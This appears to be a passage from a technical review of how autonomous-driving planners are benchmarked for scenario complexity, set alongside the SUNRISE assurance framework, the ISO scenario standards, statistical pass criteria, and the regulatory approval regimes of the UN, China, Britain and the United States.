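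The results for PPO and SMART are better evidence that BehaviorBench's interactive set is harder, because neither planner is confined to PDM's lane-following options. In IDM traffic, PPO's at-fault collision rate rose from 1.4% on the random set to 4.0% on the interactive one, and SMART's rose from 3.9% to 14.3%. The scenario selection did not use any planner's failures, so these results are a fair test of it.

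Some of the added difficulty may come from the simulator, which has no traffic lights or stop signs. At a junction where lights separated two streams of traffic in the recording, the simulated vehicles have to sort out the right of way themselves. The score weights crossing paths most heavily, so it probably selects many such junctions.

As in nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists only replay their recorded movements, but the paper's rules count any contact with them as the planner's fault. Taken literally, the rules apply even when the ego vehicle has stopped to give way and a replayed pedestrian walks into it.

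The most important gap is that BehaviorBench doesn't relate the score to failures scenario by scenario. It compares the average for the highest-scoring scenarios with the average for a random sample. This can't show whether a scenario that scores 0.6 is harder than one that scores 0.5, a distinction needed for ranking benchmarks.

They could check this with the random set alone by comparing every failed scenario with every successful one and counting how often the failed one had the higher interactivity score. A result of 50% would mean the score was no better than chance, and 100% would mean it separated failures from successes perfectly. PPO failed to reach its destination in about 78 of the 1,000 random scenarios and PDM in about 323, which is enough for a useful test. Repeating the test separately for scenarios with and without a turn or lane change would show how much the multiplier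 contributes.

### When failures select the test

Test14-hard has a more obvious selection problem. It consists of the 20 scenarios of each type in which PDM did worst, so PDM is bound to look weak on it. The table compares PDM with Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, using published scores collected in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*.

| Test set and traffic | PDM | Diffusion Planner |
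|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed traffic | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Test14-hard, replayed traffic | 65.1 | 76.0 |
| Val14, reactive traffic | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| Test14-hard, reactive traffic | 75.2 | 69.2 |

On scenarios chosen because PDM fails them, Diffusion Planner moves ahead of PDM in replayed traffic, but PDM stays ahead in reactive traffic. As in BehaviorBench, the ranking depends on the traffic as well as the scenarios.

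The set of Diffusion Planner's crashes in *PC-Diffuser* is an extreme case, because any planner that avoids even one of them will have a lower collision rate on that set than Diffusion Planner.

### Do different planners find the same scenarios hard?

When several unrelated planners struggle with the same scenario, the difficulty is less likely to reflect one planner's limitations. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (November 2026) provides suitable data because it tested five planners on the same 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, with five routes for each of 44 scenario types. The planners were PLUTO, Diffusion Planner, two that take an overhead image of the scene as input, and a language model that receives a written description.

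BehaviorBench reports broad agreement across planners about which scenario types are hard, based on colour-coded charts, but gives no correlation. The average correlation between pairs of planners, calculated from the published scores for 38 of the types, is about 0.7, which supports the paper's conclusion. Here are some of the scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine route completion with penalties for infractions.

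| Scenario type | PLUTO | Diffusion Planner | Colour image | Layered image | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow on a road between towns | 100 | 87 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| Several lane changes in a row | 84 | 89 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Pulling out of a parking space | 51 | 27 | 19 | 2 | 25 |
| Left turn without traffic lights | 31 | 18 | 40 | 13 | 39 |
| Turn with a pedestrian crossing | 10 | 17 | 11 | 16 | 25 |
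| Roadworks blocking the lane | 13 | 66 | 38 | 52 | 23 |

All five planners did well on lane changes, which is evidence against the idea behind BehaviorBench's multiplier. PDM may be unable to change lanes, but that doesn't make lane changes difficult for a planner that can. Results varied more on roadworks, where PLUTO did worst and Diffusion Planner best.

Some of the agreement may come from what the planners have in common. All five trained on the same 950 recordings and received the true positions of surrounding objects. The same controller turned their planned paths into steering and braking, and it cuts the throttle above 5 m/s (18 km/h). If the controller handles a manoeuvre badly, all five planners will score poorly on it. Each score in the table is also an average of only five drives.

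*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares a more varied set of eight planners in CARLA, some of which drive from camera images. All eight scored 27 or less on the turn with a pedestrian, so this scenario type was hard in both studies. Scores for pulling out of a parking space varied much more, with two planners scoring 100 and three scoring below 1. Diffusion Planner was one of those three, possibly because it was trained on nuPlan and not retrained for CARLA.

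### Using agreement to validate a score

Researchers could rank Bench2Drive-Plan's 44 scenario types by a complexity score calculated before any planner drove, rank them again by the planners' average results, and correlate the two rankings. A strong correlation would show that the score predicts difficulty shared by several planners.

The planners' agreement with one another limits how high that correlation can be. The formula for the reliability of averaged human ratings also works for planners. With a correlation of 0.7 between pairs, the average of five planners has a reliability of about 0.92, so even a perfect measure of their shared difficulty would reach a correlation of only about 0.96. A correlation of 0.8 would be very good, but 0.4 would leave most of the shared difficulty unexplained, and the researchers should also check whether counting nearby vehicles does as well.

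Results from the HUGSIM simulator, whose designers sorted its scenarios into four difficulty levels in advance, show why this check needs repeating. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* compiles seven sets of results on the same 436 scenarios, and in all seven the score falls at every step from "easy" to "extreme". But in a separate evaluation with a different simulator version or scenario set, all four planners scored higher on "extreme" than on "hard". One scored 28.7 on "extreme" and 16.0 on "hard".

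### A procedure for comparing whole benchmarks

To rank two benchmarks by complexity, researchers could combine these checks as follows.

Researchers comparing the two benchmarks should use one complexity measure, fix its inputs, weights and scales before scoring either benchmark, and use only information that both contain. BehaviorBench sets each component's maximum at the 75th to 90th percentile of its own data, so recalculating those limits for a quiet dataset could make it look as complex as a busy one.

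The scenarios must also be the same length. BehaviorBench's score counts the moments when time to collision is under three seconds, and a 15-second nuPlan scenario has more time for such moments than a nine-second Waymo one.

A comparison of two benchmarks' complexity should score every scenario and compare the distributions, not just the averages. Suppose all 1,000 scenarios in benchmark A score 0.4, while benchmark B has 900 that score 0.3 and 100 that score 0.9. A has the higher average, 0.40 to 0.36, but B has all the very complex scenarios.

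One benchmark is clearly more complex than another if it has a larger share of scenarios above every possible threshold. Here, A has a larger share above 0.35 and B has a larger share above 0.5, so neither is more complex overall. The researchers should say which range of scores matters for their purpose instead of reducing the comparison to one number.

**3. Researchers should run planners that had no role in building the measure.** These should include a rule-based planner that can change lanes and several kinds of learned planner, each tested in more than one kind of traffic.

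Published scores are a poor substitute for new runs. Diffusion Planner scores about 25 on interPlan in both *RAD-LAD* and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, but 52.9 in *GRID-Planner* (2026). A gap that large probably comes from differences in the planner or test setup.

**4. The definition of failure should separate crashes from getting stuck.** *nuPlan-R* (2025) counts a scenario as a success if its nuPlan score is above zero. This rule is easy to apply, but a zero can mean either a collision or almost no progress. A complexity score might predict one much better than the other, and a planner that waits too long needs a different remedy from one that crashes.

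**5. The same score should mean the same thing in both benchmarks.** Within each benchmark, failures should become more common as complexity rises. Scenarios with equal scores should also have similar failure rates in both. If planners fail in 12% of scenarios scoring about 0.6 in one benchmark but 30% in the other, the measure leaves out something that affects difficulty, perhaps poor visibility or pedestrians' behaviour. It could still be used to rank scenarios within each benchmark, but not to compare difficulty between the two.

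Changing one feature at a time would help find what is missing. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) compares edited scenarios with their originals, using only edits that leave the collision avoidable. In 82 cases where the vehicle ahead brakes, Flow Planner, another learned planner, failed in 57% of the edited versions and 14% of the originals. Diffusion Planner failed in 28% and 9%. Since each pair starts from the same recorded situation, the road and the weather can't explain the difference, though they could if researchers compared separate sets of scenarios.

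## The SUNRISE framework and the ISO standards for scenario testing

A regulator comparing automated driving systems will often receive results from several laboratories. Results for the same planner can differ for reasons unrelated to its driving. For their results to be comparable, the laboratories have to agree on five things, shown here for the left turn with an oncoming van and a pedestrian.

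| What must match | How two laboratories might differ |
|---|---|
| Scenario description | The van starts 40 metres away in one and 60 metres away in the other |
| Operating conditions | "Rain" means a wet road in one, and a wet road plus drops on the camera in the other |
| Metrics | One measures time to collision between bumpers, the other between the centres of the vehicles |
| Pass criteria | One fails the planner for any contact, the other only for contact the planner caused |
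| Simulation | The brakes respond instantly in one and after a fifth of a second in the other |

Such differences can decide whether a planner passes a test. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 m/s with 15 metres between their bumpers, and both cars are 4.5 metres long. Time to collision is 1.5 seconds if measured between bumpers but 1.95 seconds if measured between centres. If the minimum allowed is 1.8 seconds, the planner fails in a laboratory that measures between bumpers and passes in one that measures between centres.

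### One left turn through the SUNRISE framework

SUNRISE, the European project behind the review of metrics by de Gelder and colleagues, ran from September 2022 to August 2025. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the project's finished framework has five parts: scenarios, test environments, the safety argument, monitoring in service and an audit of the manufacturer. Testers search existing scenario databases through a shared interface, so SUNRISE did not have to build one huge database.

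In the framework that de Gelder and colleagues describe, the left turn would go through these steps:

1. **Create.** Engineers extract the turn from recorded traffic or write it to test a requirement, such as giving way to pedestrians. They check whether the database already holds a near-copy.
2. **Format and store.** They write the turn in a format that simulators can read. Software can check that the file follows the format, but a valid file may still describe two vehicles driving through each other, so someone should also watch the scenario play.
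3. **Select and make concrete.** A tester searches for scenarios within the system's ODD and gives every speed and position a value. The tester may favour critical or complex scenarios, common ones, or ones that fill a gap in coverage.
4. **Allocate.** The tester chooses between simulation, a test track and a mixture of real hardware and simulation. Simulation is safer for a highly critical turn, while a highly complex one may be impossible to stage on a track.
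5. **Execute.** The system drives the scenario, and the tester records its safety margins and whether it followed the rules.
6. **Evaluate.** The tester checks that the test ran properly, judges the result and works out how much of the ODD the whole set covers. Gaps send the tester back to step 3.
7. **Decide.** The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Exposure can determine how much weight each scenario gets. The outcome is a pass or a fail.
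8. **Monitor.** Once the system is on the road, the manufacturer checks whether such turns occur as often as the safety case assumed. Unfamiliar scenarios go into the databases for future tests.

The audit, as Zhang, Khastgir and colleagues describe it in *SUNRISE*, assesses the robustness of the manufacturer's safety management.

De Gelder and colleagues use complexity only in steps 3 and 4, to help testers choose scenarios and decide where to run them. It plays no part in the coverage analysis, the safety case, the decision or the monitoring. This limits the harm a poor complexity measure can do, because a high score can't make the system pass. The measure could still cause harm indirectly if it rated a dangerous scenario as simple and testers skipped that scenario.

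The two steps also need different kinds of complexity, so a single score is unlikely to serve both well. Selection depends on how hard the scenario is to drive, and allocation depends on how hard it is to stage. For example, forty people chatting on a pavement would be expensive to recreate on a test track but easy to drive past.

### A trial with a truck

Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, applied the SUNRISE framework, from requirements to safety argument, in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025). Their test case was an automated truck that reverses its trailer into a loading dock. They divided the tests between the CARLA simulator, a scale model and a full-size truck.

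They derived three measures from two safety goals: the truck must not collide, and it must not operate unless the required conditions hold. The first measure was how precisely the truck docked from a fixed starting point. The second was whether it stayed inside a safety zone when the starting point varied. The third added obstructions and changes in the surroundings.

The aim was to show that the process works, not to prove the truck safe. The work is useful evidence that testers can trace a result to the requirement behind it, but weak evidence that the process would scale to city driving, because a loading yard has low speeds and few people, and the researchers used a stand-in for the scenario database. They acknowledge that it is still difficult to judge whether a set of tests covers enough. Connected Automated Driving's *SUNRISE Safety Assurance Framework Handbook* reports that a type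 approval authority, which certifies vehicles before sale, has also demonstrated the framework.

### Gaps in the metrics

De Gelder and colleagues see a need for more research on validating, aggregating and standardising metrics.

Validating a metric means showing that it measures what testers think it measures. The review of complexity metrics mentions only one such check, a comparison of the vehicle-pair method with drivers' ratings.

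Aggregating metrics is difficult because improving one can worsen another. Adding rare scenarios makes a test set more diverse but less like real driving. Highly critical scenarios also tend to be uncommon, so they have little influence on a safety case that weights results by exposure.

Even a single metric can mislead when it reduces a test set to one percentage. One way to measure coverage is to label scenarios with standard tags and check that every tag appears. If the tags are day and night, dry and wet, and pedestrian and cyclist, then a dry daytime scenario with a pedestrian and a wet night-time one with a cyclist together give 100% coverage. But the set has only two of the eight possible combinations, and none with a pedestrian at night. Low coverage can mislead too, since some of the missing combinations may be irrelevant, such as rain inside a tunnel.

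On standardisation, de Gelder and colleagues argue that no single metric suits every purpose and that testers need several, chosen for the context. This is good advice for a developer, but a regulator cannot compare two laboratories that chose different metrics. A practical compromise would be for every laboratory to report the same small set of metrics, alongside any others it finds useful.

### What the ISO standards specify

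The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a numbered series on test scenarios for automated driving.

- ISO 34502 (2022) is a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. It covers the division of tests between simulation, closed courses and public roads, but it applies to limited-access highways, so a left turn in a town is outside its scope.
- ISO 34503 (2023) specifies how to describe an ODD.
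- ISO 34504 sorts scenarios into categories and is a source of tags for measuring coverage.
- ISO 34505 (2025) covers evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. A test case adds what a scenario lacks, including the steps, the test platform and the pass criteria.

ISO is also drafting ISO/PAS 34507 (2026), which sets out a controlled form of ordinary language for describing scenarios. This could help regulators and engineers interpret a description in the same way.

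Of these standards, ISO 34505 deals most directly with complexity. ISO's summary (2025) lists complexity, frequency and criticality as criteria for evaluating test cases. The final ISO draft (2025) defines scenario complexity as "measurable criteria to reflect dimensionality factors". A dimensionality factor is a condition that increases the number of parameter combinations that could affect the driving task. The draft groups these factors under roads, infrastructure, temporary changes, objects, environment and digital information.

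A left turn with five possible van speeds and three pedestrian behaviours has 15 combinations. Adding four kinds of weather raises that to 60, which makes the scenario more complex by this definition. The definition reflects how much can vary, which may differ from how hard the scenario is. A sudden cut-in on an empty motorway, for example, may be hard even though little varies. The draft notes that complexity can correlate with the effort of building a scenario in simulation or staging it on a road, so the ISO concept is better suited to allocating tests than to ranking scenarios by difficulty.

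The ISO series defines complexity without a formula, weights or scale, and sets no common complexity score. An annex to ISO 34505 offers a method for ordering tests by several criteria, but the annex is only informative, so a laboratory can follow the standard without using the method.

Criticality has a similar problem. The draft suggests a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact, but its definition doesn't give the weights. A longer time to collision means less danger, so that term would need a negative weight. The draft also allows a scenario's criticality to differ between systems with different ODDs. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same definition and rank the same scenarios differently.

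### A standard for trustworthy simulation

On 7 October 2026 ISO published ISO/PAS 34506 (2026), a scheme for judging whether a simulator is good enough for testing automated driving systems. It applies to open-loop and closed-loop testing. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with fewer rounds of approval than a full international standard.

Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada co-led the work. The scheme covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how testers use it (Highways News, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*).

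The evidence about how a simulator will be used matters because a simulator can be reliable for some tests but not others. If it models braking accurately but its pedestrians only replay recorded movements, it can test an emergency stop but not how a vehicle and a pedestrian negotiate a crossing.

The scheme doesn't assess individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, so laboratories need to validate these separately. It also doesn't assess how well the driving system performs. A planner can therefore fail in a fully qualified simulator, and a good result there is credible only if the scenarios and pass criteria are also sound. According to Highways News, the standard can support the evidence for approval under UN rules but doesn't replace their requirements.

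In a neighbouring field, ISO had already set out methods for simulating technologies that act before a crash, so that different assessments and tools would produce comparable results (ISO/TS 21934-2, 2024).

### Fixed rules and acceptable rates

Laboratories that use the same scenarios and simulators still need to agree on what counts as a pass. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) distinguishes prescriptive rules, which a system must always follow, from risk-based criteria, which limit how often something bad may happen.

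Myers and Saigol's main prescriptive rule is that the system must have no collisions when everyone else behaves reasonably. A single violation indicates a design flaw, and the whole system fails, however well it did in other tests. When another road user behaves unreasonably, some crashes are unavoidable, so they score how severe the outcome is and look at the rate over many tests. They treat safety margins and consideration for others in the same way. A car may have to follow more closely for a moment to avoid braking hard, but it shouldn't do so all the time.

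This distinction affects how benchmarks score encounters with pedestrians. If a replayed pedestrian walks into a stationary car, BehaviorBench counts the contact against the planner, but under Myers and Saigol's approach it would break the prescriptive rule only if the pedestrian had behaved reasonably.

For the risk-based criteria, a regulator first decides what rate of harm is tolerable. The acceptable share of tests with a bad outcome is then

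acceptable share = tolerable rate per hour ÷ times the scenario occurs per hour

Suppose the regulator tolerates one minor collision from left turns per 10,000 hours of driving, and a typical car makes two left turns an hour. The acceptable share of left turns that end in a minor collision is then 0.0001 ÷ 2 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

A laboratory simulates 20,000 turns without a collision. That sounds convincing, but a planner that only just met the limit would still have a 37% chance of a perfect result:

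(1 − 0.00005)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To bring this chance below 5%, the laboratory needs about 60,000 turns without a collision. By contrast, a single collision shows that a planner has broken a prescriptive rule.

Checking a limit on severe outcomes requires far more tests. Myers and Saigol consider a limit of one in 10 million, based roughly on the rate of fatal crashes in Britain. A planner exactly at that limit would again have a 37% chance of completing 10 million tests without a severe outcome, and the laboratory would need about 30 million tests to bring this chance below 5%.

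Regulators could instead presume that a system is safe until the tests show otherwise. Myers and Saigol calculate that a planner exactly at the limit has an 18% chance of two severe outcomes in 10 million tests. That is the chance of exactly two, but the test should use the chance of two or more, which is 26%. The chance is 8% for three or more and falls below 5% only for four or more. Anything from zero to three severe outcomes would therefore prove neither that the planner meets the limit nor that it breaks it, and the decision would depend on which of the two has to be proved.

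### Where complexity could help with pass criteria

Under this scheme, testers can run more tests on the kinds of scenario that demand more of the system. Within each kind, though, the tests must reflect how often different versions occur on the road, so testers can't pick only the most complex ones.

Suppose 90% of left turns are quiet and 10% are busy, and a planner fails in 1 of every 10,000 quiet turns and 1 of every 100 busy ones. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 900, but a laboratory that tested only busy turns would report 1 in 100.

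Testing quiet and busy turns separately, then weighting the results by how common each is, gives the right figure. It also directs most of the effort towards the turns where failures occur. Myers and Saigol note that their process works best when the tests within a kind of scenario are about equally demanding. Sorting scenarios by type alone may not achieve this, since Ponn and colleagues found much the same spread of complexity in all nine of their motorway types. A complexity score could divide each type into more even groups. To do this, it would only need to separate quiet turns from busy ones, which is easier than ranking thousands of scenarios precisely.

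Myers and Saigol leave others to set the exact rules and tolerable rates, such as the rule for when there is enough room to overtake a cyclist.

### Shared scenario collections

Few laboratories could write every scenario they need, but organisations can share scenarios through the Safety Pool database, which the University of Warwick runs with the company Deepen AI. James (2023) reports in *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* that the database had more than 250,000 scenarios and 500 participating organisations by early 2023. Members earn credits by contributing scenarios and can exchange these credits for scenarios from a restricted section, to which nobody can buy access.

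The size of the database is a poor measure of its coverage. Khastgir, who leads testing research at Warwick and co-led the simulation standard, told James that volume shouldn't be the goal and that the biggest challenge was ensuring a representative set of scenarios for each ODD. The credit system also rewards unusual contributions, which helps to collect rare events but means that a scenario's share of the database doesn't show how often it occurs.

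The French transport ministry took a different approach in DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), which lists broad types of scenario described in words. Officials and technical experts drew up the list at a seminar in September 2024. It has seven families:

- manoeuvres from driving tests
- common types of accident
- conflicts at junctions
- encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users elsewhere
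- secondary accidents involving a third road user
- situations that call for extra caution
- "respectful anticipation", or politeness

The politeness family of scenarios is unusually close to what Kondyli, Bhatt and Suchan wanted from a human-centred benchmark. In one scenario, the vehicle slows at a puddle to avoid splashing people on the pavement. In others, it lets an elderly pedestrian cross where there is no marked crossing, or approaches someone at the kerb who may be about to step out. Most benchmarks that score collisions and progress would give no credit for slowing at the puddle, and some would deduct points for the delay.

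The French list has no regulatory force, and its compilers warn against treating a safe response to every item as proof of safety. Doing so would make the regulator responsible for having chosen the right scenarios. But if a manufacturer has ignored a listed scenario within its system's ODD, the regulator has reason to suspect that the manufacturer hasn't considered everything reasonably foreseeable.

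The manufacturer would also have to identify the most severe versions of each scenario, on the reasoning that a system that responds safely to these will also cope with milder ones, such as those with lower speeds or better visibility. However, a lower speed can sometimes be more dangerous. Suppose a car is 22 metres from the point where a child will run out from behind a bus in two seconds. At 50 km/h, the car will have passed that point when the child appears. At 30 km/h, it will be about 5 metres short and must brake at 6.5 m/s² to stop in time, even if it reacts instantly. Manufacturers therefore need to search combinations of speed and timing instead of assuming that the highest speed is the worst case.

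### Should test scenarios be public?

Public scenarios let different laboratories give every system the same test and let outsiders check whether the test was reasonable. Myers and Saigol argue that pass criteria must be transparent so that developers and the public can trust the results. Safety Pool's founders add that companies shouldn't compete on safety, which means they should share the scenarios that reveal failures.

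The main objection is that developers can tune their systems to a published test, even without cheating. Poutine used the WOD-E2E benchmark's score as a training reward, and PDM chooses its paths with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's score. Such tuning can improve a system's test score more than its driving on the road.

One way to limit tuning to specific tests is to publish the type of scenario but keep the exact values secret. The French document recommends choosing concrete tests at random, and Safety Pool stores scenarios with ranges of values. A developer who knows that the test includes left turns with a pedestrian, but not the speeds or timing, has to prepare for the full range of both. Tuning of this kind has some benefit if it makes the system better at left turns in general.

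But random values make planners harder to compare. Suppose two planners would each pass 90% of all possible versions. If each is tested on its own random set of 100, their results could easily differ by 4 percentage points through luck. Testing both planners on the same secret set removes the differences caused by the choice of tests. The laboratory can publish that set afterwards, so that others can check it, and draw a new one for the next round.

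Keeping some tests secret also lets evaluators detect tuning to the published ones. If a planner passes 98% of 200 published tests but only 90% of 200 new ones drawn in the same way, the gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparability also has a limit that publication can't remove. Khastgir rejects a "golden set" of scenarios for every system, because the right tests depend on each system's ODD and design. A regulator could still compare a city robotaxi and a motorway lorry on the conditions they share, but these may be few. Keeping values secret also doesn't help when nobody thought to include a type of scenario. For example, a planner could do well on every version of every listed scenario and still drive off when a passing van hides the officer who told it to wait.

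## What regulators require at the UN and in China, Britain and the United States

A company needs more than good test results to put a driverless car on a public road. It must also go through statutory validation, which means proving to whoever the law appoints that its automated driving system (ADS) meets the legal requirements. It must provide some of that proof before launch and some after.

Under type approval, which European countries use, an authority certifies a vehicle type before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government can investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect. US manufacturers so need to know exactly what counts as a pass, whereas an approval authority can assess a long safety argument.

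| Rules | Who judges before launch | Human standard | After launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | Competent and careful driver | Monitoring, reporting and stored data | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Chinese regulators | Qualified and attentive driver | Continuing safety management by the company | Applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 |
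| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary | Careful and competent driver | Planned scheme for vehicles in use | Act passed, with detailed principles to follow |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer | None for driving behaviour | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Driving tests at the earliest stage of rulemaking |

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, governments at a UN vehicle forum approved identical ADS rules under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle produced in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition. Its members are supposed to start bringing the rules into national law or explain in writing why they can't, according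 to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The June vote therefore didn't by itself change what a company must prove in the United States or China.

The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put its expected start at about a month after the vote, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation becomes law unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. A country that objects doesn't have to apply it.

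An ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News and NHTSA describe what the manufacturer must provide:

1. A safety management system, meaning procedures for controlling risk throughout the life of the ADS, which auditors check.
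2. Evidence that its test environments, including simulators, are credible.
3. Results from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
4. A safety case that uses this evidence to argue that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.
5. Monitoring and reports once the vehicles are in use, along with equipment in each vehicle that stores safety-relevant data.

The rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, as Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes a record of that session.

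A benchmark result can therefore support an application but not decide it. Suppose a company claims that its ADS turns left across traffic as safely as a competent and careful driver. It submits 60,000 simulated turns without a collision, plus 500 turns on a track. If the ODD includes night driving but all the turns took place in daylight, the authority has good reason to reject the claim. The company could add that its scenarios had high complexity scores, but the authority would first have to accept that the scores are a valid measure of complexity.

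This flexibility suits systems with different ODDs and makes it harder for companies to tune a system to a known test. But the company writes the argument and chooses most of the evidence, so two authorities could reach different decisions on the same file.

Mutual recognition makes such differences matter more, because a company could apply wherever it expects the most lenient treatment. In January 2026 Switzerland's representative asked whether authorities that receive another country's approvals would also have to meet the competence requirements for approval authorities. Britain's representative replied that the requirements would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have to admit vehicles based on a safety case that its own officials lack the expertise to check.

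Guidance should reduce these differences. The draft covers the credibility of simulators, the content of safety cases and confirmatory tests of a manufacturer's claims. However, the forum won't vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the regulation will probably take effect before its guidance is final. The working group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

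### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 automation. A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system drives without human help in designated areas.

According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), an automated driving system (ADS) must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver doing the same driving task, and must avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. A Level 3 vehicle must also monitor whether its driver can take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the vehicle must stop as safely as it can, preferably at the roadside.

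China's approval process resembles the UN's. China's representative told a UN session in January 2026 that the national rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* ("How safe is automated driving technology?"), an article in the self-published motoring column 车市新探 (2026), describes three checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, a review of its safety case, and confirmation tests. The safety case must include a hazard analysis, the limits of the ODD, plans for handling faults, and test data.

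According to the same column, a company must validate every function before delivery and can't use customers' cars as test vehicles. The column is a weak source for legal detail, but its account of the checks is consistent with the Chinese representative's statement.

Confirmation tests could make Chinese approvals easier to compare than approvals based on safety cases alone, if every vehicle takes the same tests. But they would cover only a small part of an ADS's driving. If a company's safety case reports success in 100,000 simulated scenarios, 50 track tests can show that the simulator is badly wrong but can't confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000.

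### Britain's careful and competent driver

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would have been without those vehicles.

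A vehicle could help with one aim and not the other. For example, robotaxis could crash less per mile than careful drivers but still increase total crashes by attracting passengers who used to take the bus, which adds car journeys. A scenario benchmark can't measure this effect, because it depends on which journeys the robotaxis replace.

The Act leaves the details to the statement of safety principles. In March 2026 the government was planning a public consultation on a draft that spring. It had commissioned a study to inform the draft. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports what the public understands by "careful and competent".

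The researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants questioned experts, discussed driving scenarios, sorted types of evidence, and completed surveys before and after the workshops.

The share of participants who considered the standard a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% to 72.6%. But the workshops presented a careful and competent driver as better than average, and participants accepted the standard only once they understood it that way. The increase therefore shows support for the standard as the researchers explained it, which may differ from the one that ministers adopt. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample was small and unrepresentative.

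Participants disagreed about how high the standard should be. One thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted automated vehicles to match or beat the top 5%. The researchers recommend criteria that equate the standard with the very best drivers, which goes further than the Act's standard of "careful and competent".

People mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and showing consideration, rather than crash statistics. Rural drivers expected automated vehicles to recognise informal signals, including hand signals and flashing headlights. They also warned that strict obedience to the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road use, could frustrate other drivers, but rural non-drivers wanted no deviation from it. A planner can't satisfy both groups when custom and the Code conflict. Under the Code, for example, drivers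 should never assume that flashing headlights are an invitation to go.

The survey after the workshops asked which one type of evidence participants would trust most to show that an automated vehicle was safe.

| Most trusted evidence | Participants |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Crash, injury or death figures from real use | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
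| Performance in challenging or rare scenarios | 8 |
| Clear explanation of how the system works | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Fewer than a tenth of participants chose performance in challenging scenarios, the answer that would cover a good result on a complex benchmark. But they could choose only one answer, and an independent auditor might well rely on such a result. Participants explicitly distrusted information that came straight from manufacturers, so the public could care as much about who ran the benchmark as about how hard it was.

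### The US plan for objective tests

US federal vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well an ADS drives. A company whose vehicle lacks required equipment can apply for an exemption. One possible ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency can now adjust an exemption's conditions as the ADS improves, for instance by letting the vehicle operate beyond a small, low-speed area. An exemption is the closest thing to federal approval of an ADS, but a robotaxi that has all the required equipment doesn't need one.

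Most federal scrutiny therefore comes after launch. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which uses the reports to look for trends and open investigations. NHTSA can also raise failures that don't involve a crash. In July 2026, it warned developers about interference with first responders. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That would make it hard for a company to argue that such scenes are too unusual to test.

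NHTSA has also started work on a rule for assessing how well an ADS drives. It plans to identify "behavioural competencies", the things an ADS must be able to do, and test each one with objective, practicable and repeatable methods. It also wants measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

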